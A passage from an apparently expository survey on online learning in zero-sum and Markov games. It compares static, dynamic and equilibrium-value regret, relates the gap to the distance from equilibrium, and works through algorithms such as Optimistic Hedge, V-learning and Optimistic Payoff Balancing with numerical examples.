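$$R_1+R_2\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u(x^*,y_t)-u(x_t,y^*)\bigr).$$

In matching pennies, a fair coin earns 0 against everything, so every term on the right is 0 however far the players stray.

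If payoffs are curved, straying has a cost. Suppose each player chooses a number between −1 and 1, and the row player wins

$$u(x,y)=xy-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2$$

from the column player. At equilibrium both choose 0. Against a column player who chooses 0, a row player who chooses $x$ loses $x^2/2$, and the column player likewise loses $y^2/2$ against a row player who chooses 0. Games of this kind are called strongly convex-concave. If $\mu$ measures the curvature, which is 1 in this example, the inequality becomes

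$$R_1+R_2\;\ge\;\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\lVert x_t-x^*\rVert_2^2+\lVert y_t-y^*\rVert_2^2\bigr),$$

where the distances are ordinary Euclidean ones. With $\mu=1$, 10,000 rounds and regrets that add up to 200, the average squared distance is at most 0.04, so at most 16% of rounds can be more than 0.5 from equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that any algorithms with sublinear static regret approach the equilibrium in such games, at least in some rounds.

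We can also add artificial curvature to games that have none. We subtract $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert x\rVert_2^2$ from the row player's payoff and $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert y\rVert_2^2$ from the column player's, and add each term to the other player's payoff to keep the game zero-sum. The equilibrium of the modified game has a gap of at most $\mu$ in the original game. A larger $\mu$ brings the players to the modified equilibrium faster, but that equilibrium may be further from the original one.

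### Counting the bad rounds

Best-response regret limits how many rounds can have a large gap, even without curvature, because the players' regrets add up to the total gap. Suppose each of two players has a best-response regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds. The total gap is 200, and the average gap is 0.02. If more than 2,000 rounds had a gap above 0.1, the gaps in those rounds alone would add up to more than 200. So at most 20% of rounds have a gap above 0.1, and by the same argument at most 4% have a gap above 0.5.

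If the players' dynamic regrets over $T$ rounds add up to $S$, at most $S/\varepsilon$ rounds have a gap above $\varepsilon$. When $S$ grows like $\sqrt T$, the share of these rounds goes to zero, but their number may keep growing.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove a stronger result for the optimistic gradient method. If both players use it in a fixed zero-sum game, the sum of the squared gaps stays below some constant $C$. Each round with a gap above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so there can be at most $100C$ such rounds, however long they play. The $\sqrt T$ bound on the total gap follows from the same result, but on its own it would allow the number of such rounds to grow without limit.

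### Best, random and last rounds

The sum of the best-response regrets bounds the average gap across rounds, and therefore the smallest gap, so it can be used to show random-iterate and best-iterate convergence. It does not bound the gap in the last round.

Suppose that the gap is 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all others. The total gap is only 14 after 10,000 rounds and grows logarithmically in $T$, but the gap keeps returning to 1. This could not happen if the total gap were bounded, because each return adds another 1. Constant best-response regret for every player would therefore imply last-iterate convergence, while logarithmic regret does not.

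Which kind of convergence matters depends on the purpose of the play. Someone running the algorithms to compute an equilibrium can calculate the gap after every round and keep the best strategies, so one round with a small gap is enough. Players who receive the payoff from each round need the gap to be small in most rounds. An observer who wants to predict their later play needs the gap to be small now and to stay small.

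Players can be close to equilibrium in one round without staying there. When they use Optimistic Hedge in the two-by-two game with $\delta=0.01$, their combined distance from the equilibrium is only about 0.02 around round 2,600, and the gap is about 0.005. They then move away, and the gap rises to 0.43.

Optimistic Hedge converges in the last round in this game, but the known guarantee is weak. Cai and colleagues distinguish *uniform* rates, whose constants are the same for all games, from *universal* rates, whose constants may depend on the game. Optimistic Hedge's universal rate for the last round contains a constant of order at least $e^{1/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With $\delta=0.01$, that is more than $10^{43}$, so the bound is useless for any feasible number of rounds. Optimistic Hedge has no uniform rate for the last round, while the optimistic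 gradient method has a uniform rate of order $1/\sqrt T$ for all three kinds of convergence.

Bandit feedback makes last-iterate convergence harder still, because players have to try bad actions to learn about them. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* illustrates this with a game in which the row player pays the column player these amounts, where $\varepsilon$ is small and unknown:

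| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Row 3 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

If both players choose their third action, the gap is $2\varepsilon$. They cannot discover this by repeating those actions, because they would only see a payoff of 0. To estimate $\varepsilon$, one of them has to play its second action while the other plays its third, which makes the gap $1+\varepsilon$. A learner with no opponent has an easier task, because it finds out how good an action is by trying it.

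Algorithms that try promising but uncertain actions outright can therefore have a small total gap and still play badly from time to time, indefinitely. The paper's algorithm avoids this by playing every action often enough and changing its strategies only about $\log t$ times in $t$ rounds. If the players also see each other's actions, the gap of the current round shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability, as fast as the gap of the averages.

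### From a small gap to a short distance

All these results are about the gap, which is measured in payoffs. If matching pennies is played for a stake of $c$ instead of 1, and the players show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then

$$\mathrm{gap}=c\,\bigl(\lvert 2p-1\rvert+\lvert 2q-1\rvert\bigr).$$

The terms in the large bracket are the players' distances from the fair coin, so the gap is exactly $c$ times their combined distance.

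With a stake of 0.01, two players who always choose a side with certainty have a gap of 0.02, although each is at distance 1 from equilibrium, the maximum in this game. If they go through the usual four-round cycle for 10,000 rounds, each loses half of the rounds and could have gained 0.02 in each of those, for a best-response regret of 100. The count above therefore applies to them too. Their average gap of 0.02 is the largest the game allows, even though it looks like near-equilibrium play.

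Dividing the gap by the largest payoff would solve the problem here, but not in every game. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, consider a game with three actions each. The row player pays the column player $\gamma$ if both choose their first action, $2\gamma$ if both choose their second, 1 if both choose their third, and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma=0.01$, each player's equilibrium strategy is about 66% first action, 33% second and 1% third. If the row player always chooses the first action and the column player always chooses the third, the gap is only 0.01, even though the column player should choose the third action only about 1% of the time.

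For any fixed zero-sum game with finitely many actions, there is still a positive number $\kappa$ such that

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)\;\ge\;\kappa\cdot\text{distance to the nearest equilibrium}.$$

This inequality, called an error bound, goes back at least to Paul Tseng's work in 1995. The gap is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the strategies, so it rises piecewise linearly from 0, and the smallest slope gives $\kappa$. In matching pennies, $\kappa=c$. In the three-action game, $\kappa$ is at most $2\gamma$, so a small enough $\gamma$ makes it as close to 0 as we like.

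Such games may be rare. Anagnostides and Sandholm add a small independent random error, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every payoff. With high probability, strategies with a gap of $\varepsilon$ are then at a distance from equilibrium of at most $\varepsilon$ times a polynomial in the numbers of actions and $1/\sigma$. This is reassuring for estimated payoffs, which contain errors anyway, but less so for a game such as poker, where the rules fix the payoffs exactly and make many of them equal.

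The error bound also explains why some algorithms are fast. With a known $\kappa$, the gap of the optimistic gradient method shrinks exponentially rather than like $1/\sqrt T$, but the number of rounds needed to bring the gap down to $\varepsilon$ is a polynomial in $1/\kappa$ times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The random errors keep that polynomial moderate in size. The same argument does not work for Optimistic Hedge, whose known bound remains exponential.

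The bound may not be linear in other kinds of games. In quantum zero-sum games, players choose quantum states instead of probabilities. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that in every such game the gap is at least a constant times some power of the distance. It also proves that the power is 1 if the equilibrium states have full rank, which is the analogue of using every action.

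Curved payoffs give a quadratic bound. A game is strongly monotone if the loss gradients $V$ satisfy

$$\langle V(s)-V(s'),\,s-s'\rangle\;\ge\;\alpha\lVert s-s'\rVert_2^2\quad\text{for all } s,s'$$

with a positive constant $\alpha$. Such a game has exactly one equilibrium $s^*$. Suppose that every player moves a small part of the way from its strategy in $s$ towards its strategy in $s^*$, while the others stay put. By the condition above, the players' gains add up to at least $\alpha\lVert s-s^*\rVert_2^2$ per unit of movement, as long as the movement is small. If no player's gradient changes faster than a rate $L$ as its own strategy changes, the best step has a length of $\alpha/L$ of the way, and

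$$\mathrm{gap}(s)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2L}\lVert s-s^*\rVert_2^2.$$

In the game of choosing numbers, the gap is exactly $x^2+y^2$. Players at a distance of 0.1 from equilibrium have a gap of 0.01, and they must reduce it a hundredfold to get ten times closer. A quadratic bound is therefore weaker than a linear one when the gap is small, but its constant depends only on the curvature of the payoffs.

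In *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games*, Jordan, Lin and Zhou (2024) show that if every player in a strongly monotone game uses plain gradient descent with suitable steps, the squared distance from the equilibrium in round $T$ is of order $1/T$. The steps normally depend on $\alpha$, which players are unlikely to know, so Jordan and colleagues also give a version that works without it and is slower only by logarithmic factors. They note that outside strongly monotone games, researchers usually state last-iterate results in terms of something other than distance.

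### Approximate equilibria far from exact ones

In games with three or more players, strategies with a tiny gap can be very far from any equilibrium, even if the game is small and its payoffs are ordinary numbers. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish strategies that are *almost* at equilibrium, where nobody can gain much by switching, from strategies that are *near* an equilibrium. They compare being almost at equilibrium but not near one to a physical system that is only slightly off balance, although its point of balance is far away.

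Some three-player games have a single equilibrium and an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium that differs from it by almost 1 in the probability of an action. This happens even when $\varepsilon$ is so small that the number of digits needed to write it down is exponential in the size of the game. One player might be nearly certain to choose an action that it almost never chooses at equilibrium, yet no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching.

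Multiplication makes such small numbers possible. With three players, one player's expected payoff depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so a game of moderate size can contain a long chain of squarings. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives about $10^{-308}$. With two players, each player's payoffs are linear in the other's probabilities, and the effect is much milder. Etessami and Yannakakis show that for any two-player game and any distance $\delta$, there is an $\varepsilon$ with a number of digits polynomial in the size of the game such that every $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is within $\delta$ of an exact one. Such an $\varepsilon$ may still be far smaller than any average gap players would reach in practice.

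For any given game, a small enough gap $\varepsilon$ guarantees closeness to an equilibrium. Robert Anderson and others showed this in an older line of results summed up as "almost implies near". But as games grow, the required $\varepsilon$ can shrink so fast that the guarantee becomes worthless.

Finding strategies near an exact equilibrium is therefore harder than finding approximate equilibria. With three players, estimating even one equilibrium probability to within any constant error below 1/2 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number, a problem computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. With two players, the equilibrium probabilities are fractions, so a computer can write them down exactly, but with three or more they may all be irrational.

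A player who could gain at most 0.001 by switching usually has little reason to care how far away the exact equilibrium is. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about optimization, where people often want a solution whose value is close to the best, wherever it lies. But distance is the natural measure for somebody who uses an equilibrium to predict what people will do, and small regrets may be little help in judging whether the prediction was right.

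### Tracking error

The direct way to measure distance is to add it up over the rounds. Zhang and colleagues define the tracking error as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\lVert x_t-x_t^*\rVert_1+\lVert y_t-y_t^*\rVert_1\bigr),$$

where $(x_t^*,y_t^*)$ is the equilibrium of round $t$, assuming that there is only one. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*, use the average distance per round.

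In a fixed zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the total gap is at most the tracking error, and the tracking error is at most the total gap divided by $\kappa$, if $\kappa$ is measured with the same distance. The two are equal in matching pennies with a stake of 1. With a stake of 0.01, the cycling players have a total gap of 200 and a tracking error of 20,000. Zhang and colleagues leave tracking error out of their analysis because even for fixed games the best known bounds contain constants that can be arbitrarily large. Strong monotonicity controls those constants, and at the rate Jordan and colleagues discuss, the tracking error in strongly monotone games is at most order $\sqrt T$.

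Tracking error is also hard to use in practice because calculating it requires knowing the equilibrium. Calculating the gap requires the payoff table but not the equilibrium. A player with full feedback can calculate its own static and best-response regrets without knowing the payoff table or the equilibrium.

Duvocelle and colleagues write that convergence to a Nash equilibrium is not guaranteed even if every player has no dynamic regret. This claim needs some care when the benchmark is the best response in every round, because the players' regrets then add up to the total gap, so the average gap goes to zero. In a fixed game with finitely many actions, strategies at a distance of at least $d$ from every equilibrium have a gap of at least some positive number $g(d)$. The share of rounds in which the players are that far away is therefore at most the average gap divided by $g(d)$, which also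 goes to zero, for any number of players.

Convergence in the last round can fail, as in the example with a gap of 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 8. Duvocelle and colleagues base their remark on Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, which limits what uncoupled learners can achieve across all games. The theorem does not show that players with sublinear best-response regret could spend most rounds away from equilibrium.

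## One learner against an opponent who may do anything

The guarantees about distance from equilibrium require both players to have small regret, which a learner who controls only one side of a game cannot ensure. The opponent may be careless, know the learner's algorithm, or have aims unrelated to the payoffs. The learner can influence only what it earns, and it usually has to learn the payoffs while it plays. No algorithm can keep best-response regret sublinear against such an opponent, so the remaining benchmarks are the best fixed strategy in hindsight and the game value.

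A small zero-sum game from Maiti and colleagues shows how much the choice between static and dynamic regret matters. The learner chooses the row, and the table lists the learner's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

The game value is 0.5. The learner guarantees it by playing Top two thirds of the time, which earns 0.5 on average against either column. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is to choose a column by tossing a fair coin.

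### Avoiding losses and exploiting mistakes

Maiti and colleagues base their case for the game value on a rock-paper-scissors example in which the opponent gives up far more payoff than the static regret it causes. They compare this opponent to a firm that could have half of a market but settles for a quarter to cause its rival regret, which a firm that wants customers would not do.

The argument assumes the opponent wants a high payoff. Against weak or indifferent opponents, static regret is the better measure because it also counts the payoff a learner misses by playing safe.

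As in matching pennies, an opponent who tosses a fair coin causes static regret of order $\sqrt T$ here, even if the learner knows the table. But both rows earn 0.5 on average against the coin, so every learner's expected equilibrium-value regret is 0. The lower bound on static regret therefore does not rule out much slower growth in equilibrium-value regret.

### Why Hedge still pays the square root of T

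Hedge's equilibrium-value regret is at most its static regret, so it is at most of order $\sqrt T$. In this game it cannot be much smaller. Top earns 0.75 more than Bottom when the opponent plays Left, and 0.75 less when the opponent plays Right. Hedge's choice depends only on the running total of these differences. If the opponent chooses between Left and Right by flipping a fair coin, the total is as likely to favour one row as the other, so Hedge plays Top with probability one half on average, although the safe probability is two thirds.

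A player who plays Top half of the time earns 0.375 against Left and 0.625 against Right. The opponent can exploit this by playing Left with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{100\sqrt T}$. Over 10,000 rounds this adds only one extra Left on average, while chance alone moves the count by about 50 in either direction. The change is too small for Hedge to detect, so it keeps playing Top about half of the time and loses roughly $\sqrt T/400$, a tiny amount that still grows like $\sqrt T$.

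An opponent who sees Hedge's probabilities can do more damage by playing Left whenever the probability of Top is below two thirds and Right whenever it is above. Hedge loses about $0.057/\eta$ while raising that probability from one half to two thirds, where $\eta$ is the step size. After that, it keeps overshooting two thirds in both directions and loses about $\eta/16$ per round. A larger step size reduces the initial loss but increases the loss from overshooting. With the best step size, Hedge loses about $0.12\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, or 12 over 10,000 rounds.

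Maiti and colleagues call algorithms of this kind *myopic* because they use the payoffs of the rows but not the structure of the table or the identity of the column that produced those payoffs. They prove that all myopic algorithms have the same problem.

Estimating the table and playing the estimate's equilibrium is not enough either. Suppose every payoff in the Left column is really $\varepsilon$ lower than the learner's estimate, and every payoff in the Right column is $\varepsilon$ higher. The value is still 0.5, but the learner should now play Top with probability $\tfrac23+\tfrac43\varepsilon$. If it stays at two thirds while the opponent always plays Left, it earns $\varepsilon$ less than the value in every round. Noisy observations leave an error of order $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, and these errors add up to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Maiti and colleagues prove that this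 can happen to any learner that sees a noisy copy of the whole table after every round but ignores which column the opponent played.

### Using the opponent's actions to correct the error

The opponent has to keep playing Left to exploit this mistake, and the learner can see when it does. Suppose the learner plays Top with probability $\tfrac23+z$, starting at $z=0$, and raises $z$ by a small step $s$ after each Left and lowers it by $s$ after each Right. The correction it should have made is $z^*=\tfrac43\varepsilon$, and its payoff is $0.5+0.75(z-z^*)$ against Left and $0.5-0.75(z-z^*)$ against Right.

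Each update changes $(z-z^*)^2$ by exactly $s^2$ plus a multiple of the learner's surplus over the game value in that round. The surplus can therefore be read off from how far $z$ has moved, and adding up all the rounds gives

$$R_{\text{EV}}(T)\;\le\;\frac38\Bigl(\frac{(z^*)^2}{s}+Ts\Bigr).$$

This holds for any sequence of columns, as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. If the opponent alternates between Left and Right, the errors nearly cancel. If it keeps playing Left, $z$ passes $z^*$ and the learner starts earning more than the value.

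The starting distance $z^*$ determines the rate. If $z^*$ is a fixed number such as $1/6$, Hedge's initial distance from the right strategy, the best step size is of order $1/\sqrt T$ and the bound is $0.125\sqrt T$. If the learner knows the table to within about $1/\sqrt T$, $z^*$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$ and a step size of $1/T$ keeps the total regret below a constant.

Maiti and colleagues base their algorithm for full feedback on this effect. It first plays the equilibrium of the estimated table until it can tell which rows and columns belong to the true equilibrium, which takes order $\log T$ rounds for a fixed game. It then plays in blocks of doubling length. At the start of each block it recalculates the estimated equilibrium from everything it has seen, and during the block it makes small corrections around it. An estimate after $t$ rounds has an error of order $\sqrt{\log T/t}$, so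 the next $t$ rounds add order $\log T$ to the regret. There are about $\log T$ blocks, so the total regret is of order $\log^2 T$.

The hidden constant depends on the table and, in the worst case, grows exponentially in the number of actions used at equilibrium, because the algorithm has to estimate determinants. Maiti and colleagues saw no such growth when they ran the algorithm on tables of up to 100 rows and 100 columns, for up to 10 million rounds against an opponent who always played a best response. The regrets of Hedge and of the estimated equilibrium grew roughly like $\sqrt T$ in the same runs.

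The small corrections keep the learner close to playing Top with probability two thirds. If the opponent always plays Right, the learner therefore earns only about 0.5 per round, and its static regret is about $T/2$. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm can have both polylogarithmic equilibrium-value regret, meaning at most a power of $\log T$, and static regret of order $\sqrt T$.

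### Optimistic Payoff Balancing

With bandit feedback, the learner sees the payoff of only one cell of the table per round, and the opponent chooses the column. The opponent can avoid a column for most of the game and then start playing it. In 2021 Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband analysed a learner that adds a bonus to each estimated payoff, larger for cells it has seen less often, and plays the equilibrium of the resulting table. Its equilibrium-value regret is of order $\sqrt{nmT}$, up to logarithms, in every game with $n$ rows and $m$ columns.

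Maiti and colleagues found a fixed game in which this learner does no better than $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The payoffs are 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The opponent plays close to equilibrium for the first half of the rounds, so the learner sees some cells four times as often as others. The bonuses therefore differ between cells, which shifts the learner's strategy by about $1/\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. In the second half, the opponent plays the column that exploits this shift. The bonuses shrink so slowly that the learner's strategy moves by only about $T^{-3/2}$ per round, so correcting the shift would take about $T$ rounds. Steps of $1/T$ would correct it in about $\sqrt T$ rounds.

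Maiti and colleagues reached $\log^2T$ regret with bandit feedback, but only in two-by-two games. In September 2026, Zhang used an algorithm called Optimistic Payoff Balancing to extend this result to games of any finite size, provided that the learner sees the opponent's actions.

1. Treat a cell as paying 1, the highest possible payoff, until it has produced a set number of observations, of order $\log^2T$. If the opponent plays that column, the learner soon collects the observations. If it does not, the overestimate does no harm.
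2. Find the strategies that are nearly optimal for this table and choose one near the middle of them. It should give some probability to every row that any optimal strategy uses, and earn more than the value against every column where that is possible. This step handles games with many equilibria, where an arbitrary optimal strategy could leave no room for corrections.
3. Identify the columns that hold the learner down to the game value. An optimal strategy earns the same against all of them, so the difference between any two of these payoffs should be 0. Starting with the columns it knows best, the algorithm collects such differences and keeps only those that are certainly independent of one another despite the estimation errors.
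4. After each round, shift the strategy a little towards whatever does better against the column that the opponent has just played. Allow larger corrections for differences that are more uncertain, and make no correction if its effect might really be zero.
5. Recalculate everything when the number of observations of any cell reaches the threshold, and again each time that number doubles.

If the opponent's play between two recalculations is unbalanced, the shifts in the fourth step earn the learner more than the game value. If it is balanced, the opponent has to use the columns that the learner knows least about, which gives the learner the observations for the next recalculation. Zhang proves that the surplus makes up for the losses from estimation errors, except for an amount of order $\log T$ per stage. The number of stages also grows like $\log T$, so the total is of order $\log^2 T$.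 The learner does not need to know the length of the game or anything about its equilibria.

The guarantee is for a fixed table as $T$ grows, and for any particular $T$ there are still tables on which the learner's regret is of order $\sqrt T$. This can happen even when the opponent has only one column. If the learner has two rows whose average payoffs differ by about $1/\sqrt T$, then $T$ noisy rounds are too few to tell reliably which row is better. The guarantee is also useful only in extremely long games. For a two-by-two table and a planned run of 65,536 rounds, the threshold in the first step is 4,982 observations per cell, and the proof allows a regret of 2 for each observation, or almost 40,000 in total. Hedge with full feedback guarantees a regret of at most 302 over the same number of rounds.

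### When the learner sees only its own payoffs

All of these corrections require the learner to know which column the opponent played. Without that knowledge the rate returns to $\sqrt T$, as Ito and colleagues prove with a fixed, finite set of two-by-two games.

The game of Top and Bottom shows why. Suppose that each payoff is either 0 or 1, and that the numbers in the table are the probabilities of getting 1. A second game has the two rows swapped, so its safe strategy is to play Top one third of the time instead of two thirds. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, each row gives a payoff of 1 with probability one half in both games. A learner who sees only its own payoffs cannot tell the games apart, so it has to play Top equally often in both. That frequency is too low for the first game if it is at most one half, and too high for the second otherwise. In the game where the frequency is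 wrong, the opponent can play Left with probability above one half by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$, which is too little for the learner to detect, and gain an amount of order $\sqrt T$.

A learner who saw the opponent's actions would recognise the game within a few rounds, because Top yields 1 against Left three quarters of the time in the first game and never in the second.

Games with pure equilibria can be easier. An equilibrium is *strict* if a player who switches to any other single action does worse. If the opponent leaves a strict pure equilibrium while the learner keeps to it, the learner earns more than the value of the game, so every attempt to confuse the learner lowers the opponent's payoff. Zhang compares the known rates for fixed games as follows.

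| What the learner sees | Games | Equilibrium-value regret |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of the whole table, opponent's action | all | $\log^2T$ |
| Own payoff, opponent's action | all | $\log^2T$ |
| Own payoff, opponent's action | learner has a pure optimal strategy | $\log T$ |
| Own payoff only | strict pure equilibrium | $\log T$ |
| Own payoff only | some two-by-two games with mixed equilibria | $\sqrt T$ |

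### Games with several steps

In the games so far, an action affects only the payoff of the current round. In a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, it also affects which state the players face next. The players play $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. At every step both see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The two actions determine the learner's payoff, between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies a mixed strategy for every state at every step. With one state and one step, a Markov game is an ordinary repeated game with $K$ rounds.

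We can calculate the value of a zero-sum Markov game backwards from the last step, where each state is an ordinary payoff table with a value. At the step before, we add the expected value of the next state to each payoff, which gives another table, and we repeat this back to the first step. Equilibrium-value regret compares the learner's total payoff in each episode with this value, while static regret compares the learner's total payoff over all $K$ episodes with that of the best single policy.

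In many applications the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. A radio transmitter, for instance, may notice that its message failed without knowing which channels the others chose. The learner then cannot work out the rules by which states follow one another, however many episodes it plays, because they depend on actions it never sees. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, showed that static regret becomes hopeless in this setting. Some games with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent force every algorithm to have a static regret of at least order

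$$\min\bigl\{\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\bigr\}.$$

The proof uses a kind of combination lock with a secret code of $H$ bits, one for each step of an episode. At each step the learner presses one of two buttons. Each step also has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and one of them is on the right track. A wrong press takes the learner off the track for the rest of the episode, and only the state on the right track at the end gives a payoff. In each episode the opponent tosses a coin for every step to decide which label marks the right track. The correct button is the code's bit for that step, reversed if the right-track state is labelled 1.

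The labels are random, so the learner can't tell from them whether its presses so far have been correct. It learns only from the payoff at the end, which requires all $H$ presses to be correct. It has to search through $2^H$ combinations almost as if each were a separate action. With 20 steps that is about a million combinations, and with 40 steps about a trillion. Yet a single policy opens the lock in every episode by pressing the correct button for each label, and static regret compares the learner with this policy.

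The opponent controls which final state pays, but it could refuse to pay at any of them, so the value of the game is 0. A learner who never opens the lock therefore has no equilibrium-value regret.

Tian and colleagues therefore use the game value as the benchmark, and give an algorithm whose regret is of order $K^{2/3}$ for fixed numbers of states, steps and actions. The algorithm, a form of V-learning, runs a separate learner in every state, similar to Hedge but adapted to bandit feedback. Each learner's payoff is the reward at that step plus an estimate of the next state's value. The algorithm stores one estimate per state rather than one for each pair of actions, so it doesn't need to see the opponent's actions, and its regret bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. This matters when the learner faces several opponents, since five opponents with ten actions each have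 100,000 joint actions.

### A benchmark between the two

The game value is a low bar against an opponent who never changes its policy. From the learner's point of view such an opponent is just part of the environment, and static regret of order $\sqrt K$ is achievable. The empirical Nash-value regret that Liu and colleagues proposed in February 2026 adjusts the bar to the opponent. As in their one-step version for rock-paper-scissors, the opponent in the benchmark may use only strategies that it actually used. In a Markov game this applies to each state separately. If $y_h^k(s)$ is the opponent's strategy in state $s$ at step $h$ of episode $k$, the benchmark is calculated backwards from $V_{H+1}=0$ by

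$$V_h(s)=\max_x\;\min_{y\in\{y_h^1(s),\dots,y_h^K(s)\}}\Bigl(r_h(s,x,y)+\mathbb E\bigl[V_{h+1}(s')\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $r_h$ is the expected payoff of the step and $s'$ is the next state. The regret is the sum over episodes of $V_1$ at the starting state minus the learner's expected payoff.

This regret is at least as large as equilibrium-value regret, because restricting the opponent can only raise the value. It is at most as large as static regret. The opponent's strategy in each state is always on the list, so the policy that attains the maxima in the formula earns at least $V_1$ in every episode. The best fixed policy earns at least as much in total as that policy does. As in the one-step version, this regret equals static regret if the opponent never changes its policy.

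The benchmark is achievable because it treats each state separately. In the lock game, each final state fails to pay in some episodes, so the minimum is 0 in both, and the benchmark for the game is 0. Yet the best fixed policy opens the lock every time, because the opponent's choices in different states match within each episode. The benchmark is lower because it can combine the opponent's choices from different episodes.

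The algorithm of Liu and colleagues has an empirical Nash-value regret of order

$$\min\bigl\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\;\sqrt{LK}\bigr\},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the game. $C$ measures how far the opponent's strategies are, in total, from one fixed strategy per state, and $L$ is one more than the number of times the opponent changes its policy. Over a million episodes, the expression is 1,000 for an opponent who never changes and about 1,400 for one who changes once. If the opponent changes all the time and $C$ is about a million, it is 11,000, which is the $K^{2/3}$ rate of Tian and colleagues again.

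The learner does not need to know $C$ or $L$. It starts by assuming the opponent is fixed and tracks an upper bound on its regret. If the bound rises higher than it could against a fixed opponent, the opponent must have changed, so the learner restarts. After enough restarts, it tries a version that discards old experience faster.

### From two thirds to one half

In the worst case, this left a gap between the upper bound of $K^{2/3}$ and the best known lower bound of $\sqrt K$. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) closed it in November in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, and explained why V-learning had not improved on $K^{2/3}$.

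Suppose that, over a million episodes, the learner always reaches the same state at the second step. The opponent sets the loss in this state to 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and to 1 for the last 10,000. If the learner estimates the loss by averaging over all past visits, its estimate is still only 0.01 at the end. The learner uses this estimate at the first step. Over the last 10,000 episodes, its estimates add up to about 50, while the real loss is 10,000, so it has little reason to avoid the state.

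Forgetting faster reduces the delay but leaves fewer observations to average. With a memory of $W$ episodes, delay adds about $W$ to the regret and noise adds about $K/\sqrt W$. The two amounts are equal when $W=K^{2/3}$. With a million episodes, that makes each 10,000. The November paper proves that the V-learning method from February, run with any fixed rate of forgetting, has an equilibrium-value regret of order $K^{2/3}$ in some game, even if the opponent changes its policy at most once.

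The new algorithm keeps a large collection of candidate tables, each predicting the future cost from every state, instead of one running estimate per state. For each candidate, it learns which actions would be best if the predictions were right. It also gives each candidate an overall weight, which falls if the costs of whole episodes are higher than the candidate predicts.

Delays arise when the prediction used at one step is lower than the one used at the next. At each state, the algorithm could avoid this by following the candidate with the lowest prediction there, since that prediction is never higher than the one carried over from the step before. But this candidate may have almost no overall weight, so learning from it would be very noisy. The algorithm therefore calculates a separate mixture of candidates for each state in every episode, balancing the two problems for the opponent's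 worst possible behaviour.

The resulting empirical Nash-value regret is of order

$$H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK},$$

up to logarithms, where $S$ is the total number of states and $A$ the number of the learner's actions. The bound holds against opponents who adapt to the learner and know its policy for the coming episode. It is also a bound on equilibrium-value regret, and the dependence on $K$ is optimal apart from logarithms.

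The algorithm is far too slow to use because the collection can have up to $(HK+1)^S$ candidates, which is about $10^{37}$ for ten states, five steps and 1,000 episodes. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$. The lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, which is smaller than the algorithm's guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$.

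## Games and opponents that change over time

When an opponent changes its play only now and then, we can compare a learner with a benchmark between the best fixed strategy and the best response in every round. *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2023) illustrates this with two sellers who each charge 2 or 4 in every round. A seller who charges $p$ while the rival charges $q$ sells $4-p+\tfrac34q$ units and has no costs. The table lists the seller's profit.

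| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Charge 4 | 6 | 12 |

The best reply is always to match the rival's price. Suppose the rival charges 4 for the first third of the $T$ rounds and 2 for the rest. Always charging 4 earns $12\cdot\tfrac T3+6\cdot\tfrac{2T}3=8T$, and always charging 2 also earns $8T$. A seller who starts at 4 and switches to 2 when the rival does earns $12\cdot\tfrac T3+7\cdot\tfrac{2T}3=\tfrac{26}3T$, which is $\tfrac23T$ more. A seller who never changes price has no static regret here, although a single change would have raised its profit by 8%.

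### Limiting the number of changes

A switch-limited benchmark is the best sequence of actions in hindsight that changes action at most $C$ times. The regret against it is

$$R_C(T)=\max_{\substack{a_1,\dots,a_T\\ \text{at most }C\text{ changes}}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(x_t,y_t).$$

With $C=0$ this is static regret, and with $C=T-1$ it is best-response regret. Against the rival in the pricing game, $C=1$ is enough to reach the best response in every round.

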